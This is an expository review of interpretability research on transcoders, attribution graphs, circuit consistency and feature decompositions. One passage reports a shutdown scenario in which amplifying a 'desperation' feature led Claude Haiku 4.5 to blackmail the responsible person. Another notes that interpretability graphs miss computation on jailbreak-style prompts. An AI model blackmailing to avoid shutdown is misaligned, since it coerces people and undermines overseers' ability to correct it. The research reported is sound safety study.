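In May 2026, Anthropic described two features, A and B, in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Both were active on the word "green" when the prompt asked for the colour of grass, both promoted words related to green, and the texts that activated them most looked similar. Reversing feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while reversing feature A had no effect. Feature A's strongest connections led to later features for hexadecimal colour codes, which are six characters long and used in web pages. When the prompt asked for the hex value of green, reversing feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. A filter based on the first prompt would have discarded feature A, even though the model uses it on the second.

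The researchers then asked whether a feature's connections to later features could show in advance which of several similar features matters on a given prompt. They collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, where reversing only one of them changed the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. The score was

(rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

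which is 0 for a perfect ranking and averages 0.5 for random guesses.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| These texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| These texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The standard descriptions were barely better than guessing. Adding downstream features to them improved the score from 0.446 to 0.355, which in a group of four is like moving the right feature from an average rank of 2.3 to 2.1. The gain is modest and comes from ten groups, and the researchers presented the work as preliminary, but it suggests that a feature's connections contain information about its role that its activating texts don't.

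They also applied the idea to a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and can blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the situation as a test and does not blackmail anyone. Among several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than talking about it. Strengthening that feature, but none of the others, led the model to blackmail.

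Downstream connections can help narrow down the candidates before an experiment. They are less useful as proof that the model uses a feature, because they lead to other learned features, some of which may also be dataset features.

### Filtering links

A dictionary also contains links that the model doesn't use. With millions of features in the same residual stream, few virtual weights are exactly zero, and even a large one may connect features that are never active on the same input. Ameisen and colleagues call such weights interference. When they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

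Their remedy is to weight each link by how strongly the two features are active together. If V is the virtual weight from a source feature to a target feature, and a_s and a_t are their strengths, the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA, is

TWERA = V × average(a_s × a_t) / average(a_t)

where the averages run over a large collection of tokens. This equals V times the source's average strength, with each token counted in proportion to the target's strength. If the features are never active together, TWERA is zero. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game feature's links by TWERA, many more of them made sense.

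However, one feature may be absent because the other has switched it off. Suppose a target T receives input from features A, B and C, with virtual weights of 2, −4 and −3. T's strength is the ReLU of the weighted sum of their strengths. The strengths on four tokens are as follows.

| Token | A | B | C | Total input to T | Strength of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
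| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

T's average strength is 1. The average of A's strength times T's is (2 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1, so the link from A keeps its full weight of 2. B and C are never active together with T, so their links both have a TWERA of zero.

This is right for B. T would be off on the fourth token even without B, so B's link has no effect on any of the four tokens. But C's link does have an effect, because A would have switched T on at the third token without C. TWERA erases C's link because the effect was strong enough to turn T off completely. If A had a strength of 3 on that token, the total would be 6 − 3 = 3, and C's link would keep a negative value.

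Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA handles inhibition badly. They also found that many extremely small virtual weights had a large TWERA, so the measure does more than remove interference. For example, if a source has a strength of 30 whenever the target is active, a weight of 0.1 gives a TWERA of 3, more than the link from A. TWERA also leaves out paths through attention heads. Since Anthropic used TWERA to choose the downstream features in its experiment, a feature that works mainly by inhibiting others could easily have had misleading connections there.

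A simpler alternative is to study only features that are active in a narrow domain. For two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues kept the features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 problems and examined the virtual weights between them without reweighting. Most of the links were interpretable. This method keeps inhibitory links because C only needs to be active somewhere in the domain, not at the same time as T. However, it may also keep some interference, and it covers only one task.

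### Passing a test by overlap

Causal filters can also keep features that they should remove. In the example of the unused curve, the model's output at (3, 4) is 2 + 6 = 8. Deleting the SAE's feature for that piece of the curve moves the activation to (0, 0), and the output falls to 0. Raising the feature's strength by 1 moves the activation to (3.6, 4.8), and the output rises to 10.2. The feature passes both tests because its direction overlaps with x and y, which the model does use.

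Moving the point off the curve is a more informative test. Going from (3, 4) to (3, 2) lowers the output by 4, or 2 for each unit of y, and the same change in y would have this effect at any x. Leaving the curve has no special effect, so the curve plays no part in the computation. This test is much harder in a language model, because a researcher would first have to know that there is a curve and which changes lead away from it.

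Korznikov and colleagues provide evidence that overlap is a problem in practice. They used RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether an intervention can change one fact without changing others. For example, a researcher replaces some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. Training selects which features to replace. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.72, and SAEs whose output directions had to stay close to random ones scored 0.73.

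Those directions could still turn partway towards the ones the model uses, and that was apparently enough. SAEs with fixed random directions scored lower, at 0.57 to 0.62, so the test has some value. But a high score shows only that some combination of features can control the right part of the activation, not that any one of them is a variable in the model's computation.

### Features the dictionary lacks

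The dictionary contains only features for pieces of the unused curve and does not include the variables the model uses, x and y. A perfect filter would therefore delete every feature in the dictionary.

Korznikov and colleagues measured how serious this problem can be by training SAEs on artificial activations that had 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the right number of features and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK SAEs found 43% of the true features, and the other three designs found 7% to 9%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common.

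When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE found 99.9% of them, but the other three still found almost none. Korznikov and colleagues note that earlier experiments with artificial data gave more encouraging results but typically used only about twice as many features as dimensions, while theirs used 32 times as many. Their data was still simpler than a real network's, because its features occurred independently of one another. For the three weaker designs, even a perfect filter would leave a dictionary missing more than 90% of the true features. Pooling features from several training runs would probably not help much, because each run would tend to miss the same rare ones.

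## How well the assembled circuits describe the model

A circuit built from an incomplete dictionary may still usefully describe the model. To judge such a circuit, we need to know whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on it, whether it is specific to that behaviour, and whether it uses the same steps as the model.

A circuit can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a model can name a country's capital by route A or route B, and both routes need a component E that helps process the prompt. E and A together are sufficient, because they give the right answer with everything else switched off. But A isn't necessary, since B still works without it. E is necessary, but if the model also needs it for arithmetic, it isn't specific to capitals. A lookup table of countries and capitals would be sufficient even if the model works in a different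 way.

Researchers test sufficiency by replacing everything outside the circuit with averages, or by running a replacement model by itself. The "faithfulness" score for sparse feature circuits also measures sufficiency, despite its name. Replacement and completeness scores are less strict tests of sufficiency. To test necessity, researchers remove the circuit from the model and see whether the behaviour stops. To test specificity, they compare this damage with the damage from removing other tasks' circuits. To test whether the circuit uses the model's own steps, they change an intermediate step and check whether later steps respond as the circuit predicts.

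Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity too strict a standard for many mechanisms, because several often contribute to the same answer in parallel. They put more weight on mechanistic faithfulness, which they tested by perturbing features.

### Perturbation tests

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues deleted every feature in the attribution graph, one at a time, and measured how much each later feature changed. They compared these changes with the graph's estimates of how much each feature influences later ones. The average Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was 0.72. A feature's influence on the output predicted the effect of deleting it better than its direct links or its strength did.

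This is good evidence that strong links in the graph tend to correspond to strong effects in the model. But the comparison used absolute values, so it didn't test whether the graph correctly shows which features promote others and which suppress them.

Some of the links were also almost certain to pass the test. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) writes to many layers, and in the original model the later writes may be consequences of the earlier ones, so changing all of them during a run could count the same effect twice. The researchers therefore calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let the model respond freely only after that range. They also keep the attention patterns fixed. If the graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word, then deleting A weakens B almost by construction, because the path between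 them is a fixed linear map, and only the effects on C and the word really test the graph.

A broader test made the same change to the original model and to the local replacement model, then compared how their activations changed. One layer later, the activation changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At that similarity, even the best rescaling would leave an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error was in the direction of the activation change rather than its size.

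The discrepancies compounded over later layers, and the sizes of the changes became especially unreliable. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model doesn't recalculate the factors that rescale the residual stream. An attribution graph therefore seems a fairly good guide to the effects of a change a few layers later, but a much worse one many layers later. The largest dictionaries were slightly less faithful than smaller ones, although they reconstruct activations better.

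The case studies used a more lenient test. The researchers usually changed a whole supernode at once, tried several ranges of layers, and reported the range with the largest effect. Setting the features' strengths to zero often did too little, possibly because the dictionary captures only part of each mechanism, so they had to reverse the strengths or change them even more. These tests can show that a group of features matters in roughly the expected way, but the graph's predictions are much more detailed, covering every feature at every layer.

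Even so, some results are hard to explain unless the graph is partly right. On "calc: 36+59=", reversing the features for the final 6 changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from 95 to 98. The first digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. But reversing the features for the final 9 changed the answer to 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

Friedman and Song (*Circuit-Diff*, 2026) also found that groups of features are much easier to test than single ones. They edited a fact in Gemma-2-2B, for example moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and looked for features that appeared in the attribution graph after the edit. Single features rarely had much effect on the unedited model's answer. Over 24 edits, injecting the top 5% of the new features together raised the new answer's logit by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by their influence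 in the graph. Choosing features by influence worked about as well for suppressing the old answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. This is a subjective judgement and a rough guide to how often the whole method succeeds, but it matters because the published case studies come from the successful quarter.

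### Consistency and specificity

An attribution graph describes one prompt. To describe how a model performs a task, a circuit should contain much the same parts on different examples of the task and different parts from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call these properties consistency and specificity, and tested them on six tasks:

- two-digit addition
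- evaluating Boolean expressions, such as "true and (false or true)"
- indirect object identification, which means completing sentences such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" with the right name
- multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage
- the easy and the challenging science exam questions from the benchmark ARC, as two separate tasks

The experiments used five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction training, and Qwen3 4B. The circuits consisted either of whole components (attention heads and MLP layers) or of individual MLP neurons. Each model had 234 to 1,188 components and roughly 230,000 to 350,000 neurons.

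Li and Subramani used two methods, RelP and EAP-IG (a form of attribution patching with integrated gradients), to estimate the importance of every unit on each of 1,000 examples per task. They kept the top 10% of units as each example's circuit and defined the task's circuit as the units that appear in at least half of the examples' circuits. They measured consistency by reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. For instance, if three examples have the circuits {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}, the task's circuit is {1} and reuse is 50%.

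They then set the task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Removing any large part of a model does some damage, so they compared the result with removing a random set of units from outside the circuit, matched for number and type:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

If the original accuracy is 90%, and removing the random set lowers it to 80% while removing the circuit lowers it to 35%, necessity is 0.5. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing the other five tasks' circuits.

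| Circuit | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The component circuits were consistent but hardly specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons appeared on most examples of a task. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

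Addition was a partial exception. Li and Subramani compared pairs of component circuits and removed only the components in one task's circuit that weren't in the other's. This reduced accuracy on addition by 95%, compared with 25% for the other tasks. For most tasks, removing the unshared components hurt accuracy on other tasks at least as much as on the task whose circuit contained them.

The component circuits depended heavily on the method used to find them. EAP-IG's and RelP's circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. Both methods estimate effects, so at least one of them must often be missing important components or including unimportant ones.

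Li and Subramani tested whether learned features combine the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons. They used Gemma-2-2B and public SAEs with about 16,000 features for the residual stream after each of the 26 layers. Average reuse was 17.3% for features, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and at least 91% on every task for components. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from addition, where reuse was 4% for neurons and 41% for features. The specificity gap, measured here as a share of each task's original accuracy, was 28.3% for features and 29.7% for neurons. Necessity was also similar for the two.

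The feature circuits averaged 226 features, about a tenth of the neuron circuits' average of 2,242 neurons. Part of this difference comes from how Li and Subramani selected the components. They took the top 10% of all neurons, but only the top 10% of features whose strength differed between an example and its altered version, which made the feature circuits for single examples roughly 8 to 22 times smaller from the start. A residual-stream feature can also carry the combined output of many neurons. Still, deleting a few hundred features did about as much damage as deleting a few thousand neurons, even though the SAEs' error terms stayed in place and could have preserved some of the deleted information.

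A feature circuit can be consistent across examples and still miss the main step, which in indirect object identification is choosing the correct name. Deleting the 256 features that appeared on at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but deleting the top 10% of features on each example made the correct name at least 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from example to example.

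If the model represents "the person who receives the object" as a single variable, the SAE may have split it into many features for particular names or contexts. Merging those features could then make the circuits more consistent, but Li and Subramani didn't test merged groups. They tried SAEs four times as large on three tasks, and reuse stayed the same on two and fell slightly on addition. Splitting in larger dictionaries therefore doesn't seem to explain the low reuse. They didn't test CLTs, larger models or tasks with several steps. For now, a feature circuit from one prompt is weak evidence about which features the model will use on the next prompt.

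### A known mechanism

Researchers can rarely check a circuit found in a language model against a known correct circuit. One exception is the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, where an earlier study found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tests whether a CLT also finds this mechanism. Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, an average of 79 of which were active per token. The company built an attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and took the 16 features with the strongest links to each of the ten most likely answers. It then ran the same sentence with about 100 different starting years and calculated how much each feature directly promoted or suppressed every possible final year.

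Many of the most influential features promoted larger numbers, and the texts that activated them most contained rising sequences of dates, prices or other quantities. But some of these features didn't compare the final year with the starting year. The one with the strongest link to "18" promoted years above 60 more or less regardless of the starting year, so it promoted 62 even after 90. Other features were very narrow. One had an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11, which looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a general comparison.

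The graph also contained features with no obvious role in the known mechanism. One promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another promoted even numbers after odd starting years and was most active just before the second half of a contrast, such as "pros and cons". A third promoted multiples of five.

The CLT therefore found relevant parts of the computation with little manual work, but its account was less tidy than the one based on neurons. Choosing features from a single prompt may partly explain this. A feature that responds only to 11 will look important when the starting year is 1711, and Goodfire suggests that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The features with no obvious role could also be real mechanisms that the earlier study missed. Goodfire measured only the features' direct effects on the output at the last token position and didn't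 delete any of them, so we can't tell from the replication which account is closer to what the model computes.

### What error nodes hide

An attribution graph can be hard to trust because its links are wrong, or it can reveal too little to explain what the model did. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a macro that finds passwords, with the letters of the request scrambled and oddly capitalised. The model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

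This isn't surprising, because the CLT was trained on little text of this kind. But it's a serious limitation for safety research, where unusual prompts are often the ones that matter. It also shows why an average error rate is a poor guide to any particular graph. A CLT can have a small error on ordinary text and still miss nearly everything on an attempted jailbreak.

Error nodes can also absorb changes to the model. Friedman and Song used the same CLT before and after editing a fact in the model. The median replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but hardly changed on prompts about related facts. The CLT's features could no longer reproduce the computation that the edit had altered, so the error nodes accounted for the rest. Training the CLT further on general text from the edited model didn't restore the score.

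The features in a graph can have misleading labels. In the addition study, Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled a feature for adding 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, because they had looked only at texts that activated it. They found the mistake by running every two-digit addition problem. Most behaviours have no complete list of possible inputs to run, so similar mistakes about a "harmful request" feature would be much harder to find.

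### Features that matter by staying off

Attribution graphs normally show only active features, but a model's answer may depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the prompt mentions a familiar person. To explain why the model gives a made-up answer about an unfamiliar person, we need to know why these features stayed off, but the graph omits them because they are inactive.

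Researchers can add inactive features to a graph if they know which ones to look for. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and looking at features active on either. This method requires a good guess about what to compare. One suggested alternative that avoids this guess is to look for features that would become active if a single other feature were deleted.

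### Why the model looked there

The most systematic gap in the original attribution graphs is that they take the attention patterns as given. For some prompts this leaves out nearly everything of interest.

For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects "Sally" features on the earlier word directly to the output. This shows that the model produced "Sally" because the name had appeared before, but not how it found the right word to copy. Models often do this by induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what came next.

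The same happens when Haiku has to choose whether World War II ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865. It answers "B", and the graph traces this answer to the letter B next to 1945, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap a few months later. Like Ge and colleagues, they split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Ignoring constant offsets and reconstruction errors,

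score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢ · Wdⱼ)

where fᵢ are the feature strengths at the position that is looking (the query), gⱼ are those at the position it might look at (the key), dᵢ and dⱼ are the features' directions, and W is a fixed matrix for the head. If two features have strengths 2 and 3, and dᵢ · Wdⱼ is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The new method also calculates how much each head contributes to each link in the attribution graph, so researchers know which heads' scores to examine.

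Finding each head's share of a link is difficult when the link spans many layers. With 20 heads per layer and the option of bypassing them, there are 21 routes through one layer and more than 4 million through five. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using SAE features in the residual stream at every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer. The drawback, as usual with SAEs, is that links through MLP layers may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

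In the "Aunt Sally" example, the researchers found that some heads first carry information about "Aunt" to the word "Sally", where features for the name of an aunt or uncle become active. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features in those heads' scores, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

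For the multiple-choice question, the important heads attend to "correct answer" features, which are active on the tokens around "1945". These heads have a general tendency to attend to correct answers, which is stronger when the prompt calls for a choice. The researchers confirmed the mechanism by weakening the features on option B and adding them to A or C. They could only partly trace how the model produces these features, because error nodes hide the inputs that come from other tokens.

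The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others when they clash. Haiku doesn't seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with "yellow". The features on "banana" that feed into the answer were similar whether the prompt said "yellow" or "red", so the old graphs couldn't explain why the answers differed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

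Explaining a position's score doesn't fully explain how much attention it gets, because that also depends on the scores at other positions. With only two positions, one with a score of 3 gets 95% of the attention if the other has a score of 0, but only 27% if the other has a score of 4. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores at every position, but have to look by hand for the ones that matter. Heads can also compensate for one another. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, the researchers needed to change fewer than half as many heads when they prevented the rest from adjusting.

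The number of feature pairs is another obstacle, since 100 active features at each of two positions make 10,000 pairs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the joint space of queries and keys into a few low-dimensional components that people can interpret. Another approach makes attention part of the replacement model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes how the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University added interpretable attention nodes to circuit graphs alongside the transcoder features. Researchers can now generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

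## Whether one decomposition per layer can be right

Larger dictionaries could shrink the error nodes, and better methods for attention could fill in steps that attribution graphs leave out. Neither would help much if a layer has no single list of features that suits everything later layers do with it.

### The range of views

In his January 2025 reply to Chughtai and Bushnaq, Mendel set out several views on how much researchers can learn from a layer's activations alone. The most optimistic is that the activations and a few sensible assumptions are usually enough to identify the right features, so researchers would need to look at later layers only in edge cases. They might assume that features are sparse and correspond to directions, and that if a space splits into independent parts, such as colour and shape, those parts are the right features.

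A less optimistic view is that many sets of assumptions are plausible, each leads to a different decomposition, and researchers can tell which one is right only by looking at later layers. Mendel thought the decompositions might then be easy to convert into one another, because each feature in one is a combination of a few features in another. In that case, finding any of them is real progress. He also thought they might be hard to convert, in which case a researcher who starts with the wrong one has gained little. The most pessimistic view is that the right features depend so closely on how the model uses them that any decomposition made in isolation is misleading.

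The layer-by-layer strategy makes sense if good assumptions are mostly enough or if the decompositions convert easily. Mendel and Bushnaq disagreed about whether assumptions are enough for the coloured shapes. Mendel thought researchers could notice from the activations alone that the space factors into colour and shape. Bushnaq answered that this structure can be present without the model using it.

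Mendel's comment also mentioned the question of whether to supplement superposition or replace it. Superposition describes an activation as a sparse sum of feature directions, but it doesn't explain why those directions are arranged as they are. Researchers could supplement it by keeping the features and adding a theory of their arrangement, which might explain why similar animals have similar directions. Replacing it would mean describing activations in entirely different units and explaining SAE features as a by-product. Existing dictionaries would still be a good starting point if superposition were supplemented, but perhaps not if it were replaced.

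### The case against, in four premises

The objections in this exchange add up to an argument with four premises:

1. Several decompositions fit a layer's activations about equally well.
2. What later layers do with the activations decides which decomposition is right.
3. Different circuits in one model may need different decompositions of the same layer.
4. Converting a wrong decomposition into the right one takes about as much work as starting again.

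If conversion is cheap, the other premises show only that dictionaries need repairs, which Mendel had already granted.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's retrained transcoders shared few of their features, which is good evidence that several decompositions fit the same layer. But about half the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs recurred in nearly every run, so sensible assumptions seem to determine much of a dictionary. Every run used the same sparsity constraint and the same text, though, so the recurring features could reflect those choices rather than the model.

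The commenter who defended SAEs had a more basic objection, that there is no question for the later layers to settle. On this view, asking whether the model uses "red square" or "red" and "square" makes no sense, because it doesn't use human concepts at all. It has its own language, which the researcher has to translate. A translation at another level of abstraction can still be accurate, and may even be more useful.

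Bushnaq's reply that raw neurons also preserve all the information is a good answer to the claim that a decomposition is good enough if the right features can be recovered from it. It is a weaker answer to the claim that SAE features are valuable because people can read them, since most researchers at the time thought people could not read neurons. Whether a readable translation is enough also depends on its purpose. It may be enough to check whether a model represents some dangerous topic, but the red triangle example showed that it can fail to predict what a model does with a new input.

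Information about later use is sometimes easy to get. One reader pointed out that in the x² example, the gradient of the output with respect to the neurons is always a multiple of the output weights, so a principal component analysis of the gradients, which finds the directions in which they vary most, immediately gives the one important direction. This supports the premise that later use determines which decomposition is right, but it also suggests that researchers may be able to add this information without giving up dictionaries.

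### Animals and attributes

Even a researcher who looks ahead may find that no single dictionary is right. Bushnaq argued this using the example of a model that stores animals both as individual items and as combinations of attributes.

The example shows why an activation need not be the sum of all the features that later layers can read, each along a direction. Bushnaq thinks people often assume, without noticing, that it must be.

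Suppose a model has features for 1,000 animals, all in a 50-dimensional subspace of its activation space. Fifty directions for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length span this subspace, so every animal is a combination of attributes. Some circuits use the animal directions, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others use the attribute directions, for example to work out that a furry animal might trigger allergies. The model may also use the size direction for houses and economies.

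Two attributes are enough to see the problem. Let size be (1, 0) and furriness (0, 1), and let the animals be

elephant = (0.8, −0.6), bear = (0.8, 0.6), mouse = (−0.8, 0.6).

A circuit that reads the bear direction gets 1 for a bear, 0.28 for an elephant and −0.28 for a mouse, so a threshold is enough to pick out bears. A circuit that reads the size direction gets 0.8 for a bear.

If the dictionary consists of animals, the bear circuit needs one link, but the size circuit needs a link to every animal. If it consists of attributes, the size circuit needs one link and the bear circuit needs two, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The animals alone rebuild the bear's activation, and so do the attributes, so including both at full strength gives (1.6, 1.2), twice the bear's activation. Halving all the strengths corrects the sum, but then the size circuit gets 0.4 from the bear feature and 0.4 from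 the size feature. With 1,000 animals and fifty attributes, the numbers of links are as follows, ignoring interference between animals.

| Dictionary | Links into a circuit that reads one animal | Links into a circuit that reads one attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1 | 1,000 |
| Attributes | 50 | 1 |
| Both, at half strength | 51 | 1,001 |

The graph for a single prompt would look tidier because only a few animals are active at a time, but the links shown would vary from prompt to prompt.

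Several readers objected that such a model has no real concept of an elephant, because it cannot give an elephant arbitrary attributes or tell an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. They concluded that the attributes are the basic units and that a good dictionary should find them. Bushnaq replied that the model can represent a tiny elephant by adding the "tiny" and "elephant" directions, with some interference. The interference would be around 1/√50, or 0.14, which is normal for directions in a 50-dimensional space. Calling the attributes basic also doesn't simplify the graph. Some combinations of attributes still have their own circuits, which are very hard to recognise in a graph made of attributes.

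Another reader imagined fine-tuning the model to learn which animals' names score well in Scrabble. New circuits might then respond to the old elephant attributes plus "high-scoring", while the old circuits still responded only to the old ones. An interpretability tool that labelled both as "elephant" would hide the difference. Bushnaq accepted the warning, but thought the same could happen in any model whose elephant direction shifts a little during fine-tuning.

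A third suggestion was to choose the shortest description for each input separately, such as "rabbit" for an ordinary rabbit and "rabbit" plus "cute" for an especially cute one. But the strengths in these descriptions are not the numbers that the circuits read. If "cute" has a strength of 1, a circuit that reads the cute direction gets 1 plus whatever cuteness is already part of "rabbit".

The example shows that a model could work this way, but it is not evidence about real models. Bushnaq guesses that models commonly do, because a language model seems to consist of many circuits with little reason to share a set of directions. Drori's sparsely connected transcoders fit this idea, since they used separate features for many animals where one "animal" feature would have been enough, but a penalty that favours splitting features could have the same result.

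### What conversion would cost

The same examples show when conversion is easy. Nine colours and nine shapes give 81 combinations and 18 separate parts. Each combination involves one colour and one shape, so a table that converts between the two dictionaries has 162 nonzero entries out of 1,458. Mendel had this kind of simple relation in mind. A table that converts between animals and attributes can have all 50,000 entries nonzero, because every animal has some value for every attribute.

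A computer can easily handle a table of 50,000 numbers, but finding out which fifty directions to convert to is hard. A researcher with a dictionary of animals has to learn this from the later circuits, just as a researcher without a dictionary would.

Karvonen found that brief fine-tuning gave ordinary SAEs most of the benefit of end-to-end training, which is the best evidence that repairs can take little compute. But Karvonen measured how well the SAEs preserved the model's output. A dictionary of animals and a dictionary of attributes would preserve it equally well, so a good score doesn't show that the repaired SAE's features are the model's own.

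A wrong dictionary might also save work without being converted. One reader of the post suggested that researchers who can tell features of the model from features of the data could use that ability to compare methods for finding features, and so search for better ones. On that view, a wrong dictionary is useful as something to test against. Of the four premises, the claim that conversion takes as much work as starting over has the least evidence.

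### Circuits made of neurons

Bushnaq used raw neurons as an example of a decomposition that preserves everything and explains little. By late 2026, several groups were defending MLP neurons as a good decomposition.

At ICML 2026, Arora and colleagues presented neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement that were as small and as faithful as circuits of SAE features. This result required both RelP and the use of neurons inside each MLP layer. With integrated gradients instead of RelP, the SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller. The SAE circuits had one advantage in the comparison because they could include error terms as nodes.

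The neuron circuits are less compact when one counts links. Arora and colleagues kept only the strongest links between the 1,000 most influential neurons, and they needed about 100,000 links to reach a faithfulness of 80%. That graph isn't simple for the task of choosing between "is" and "are", so it falls short by Chughtai and Bushnaq's standard that the best decomposition gives the simplest causal graph.

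Their second test used the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct they found 257 neurons with large effects, and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", that matched what Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and knew the earlier result, which makes the match less striking. But changing the neurons' strengths had the expected effects for every group except "state". Changing a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the name of the state on most of 50 such questions.

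A 2025 comparison by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic had favoured transcoders. However, Arora and colleagues point out that the reported neuron results came only from selecting neurons by how active they were, not from applying gradient-based tracing to neurons. A threshold on activation keeps neurons that are strongly active but irrelevant to the answer, and drops weakly active ones that matter. This hurts transcoder features less, because training has already set most of them to zero. The 2025 result therefore doesn't show that neurons make worse circuits when researchers select them by their effects.

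These findings support the premise that several decompositions fit, since two quite different sets of units account for the same behaviour about equally well. They also give researchers a reason to prefer neurons. The layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so neurons are units of the model's own computation, whereas an SAE's features depend on the penalty and dataset used to train it.

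Neurons also avoid part of the problem with animals and attributes. One neuron can read the size direction while its neighbour reads the bear direction, so we don't have to choose which direction belongs in a dictionary for the residual stream. But the links between neurons can still be complicated. If 1,000 earlier neurons each write one animal's vector, the neuron that reads size is linked to all of them.

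### How much a neuron means

Small circuits are of limited use if people can't tell what the neurons in them do. Cammarata argues that people usually can, and that the famous counterexamples were mistakes. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. Researchers took this to be superposition and assumed that later neurons read the car feature back out. Cammarata now says that the activations did contain this pattern, but that nothing in the model reads it. Chughtai and Bushnaq apply the same test to SAE features, checking whether the model uses them.

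Another example is a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata reinterprets it as a detector of V shapes, which appear in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table, and round shapes inhibit it. Many language neurons that still look mixed developed through what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. For instance, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

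He also found that much of the difficulty in interpreting neurons came from the network's design. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were.

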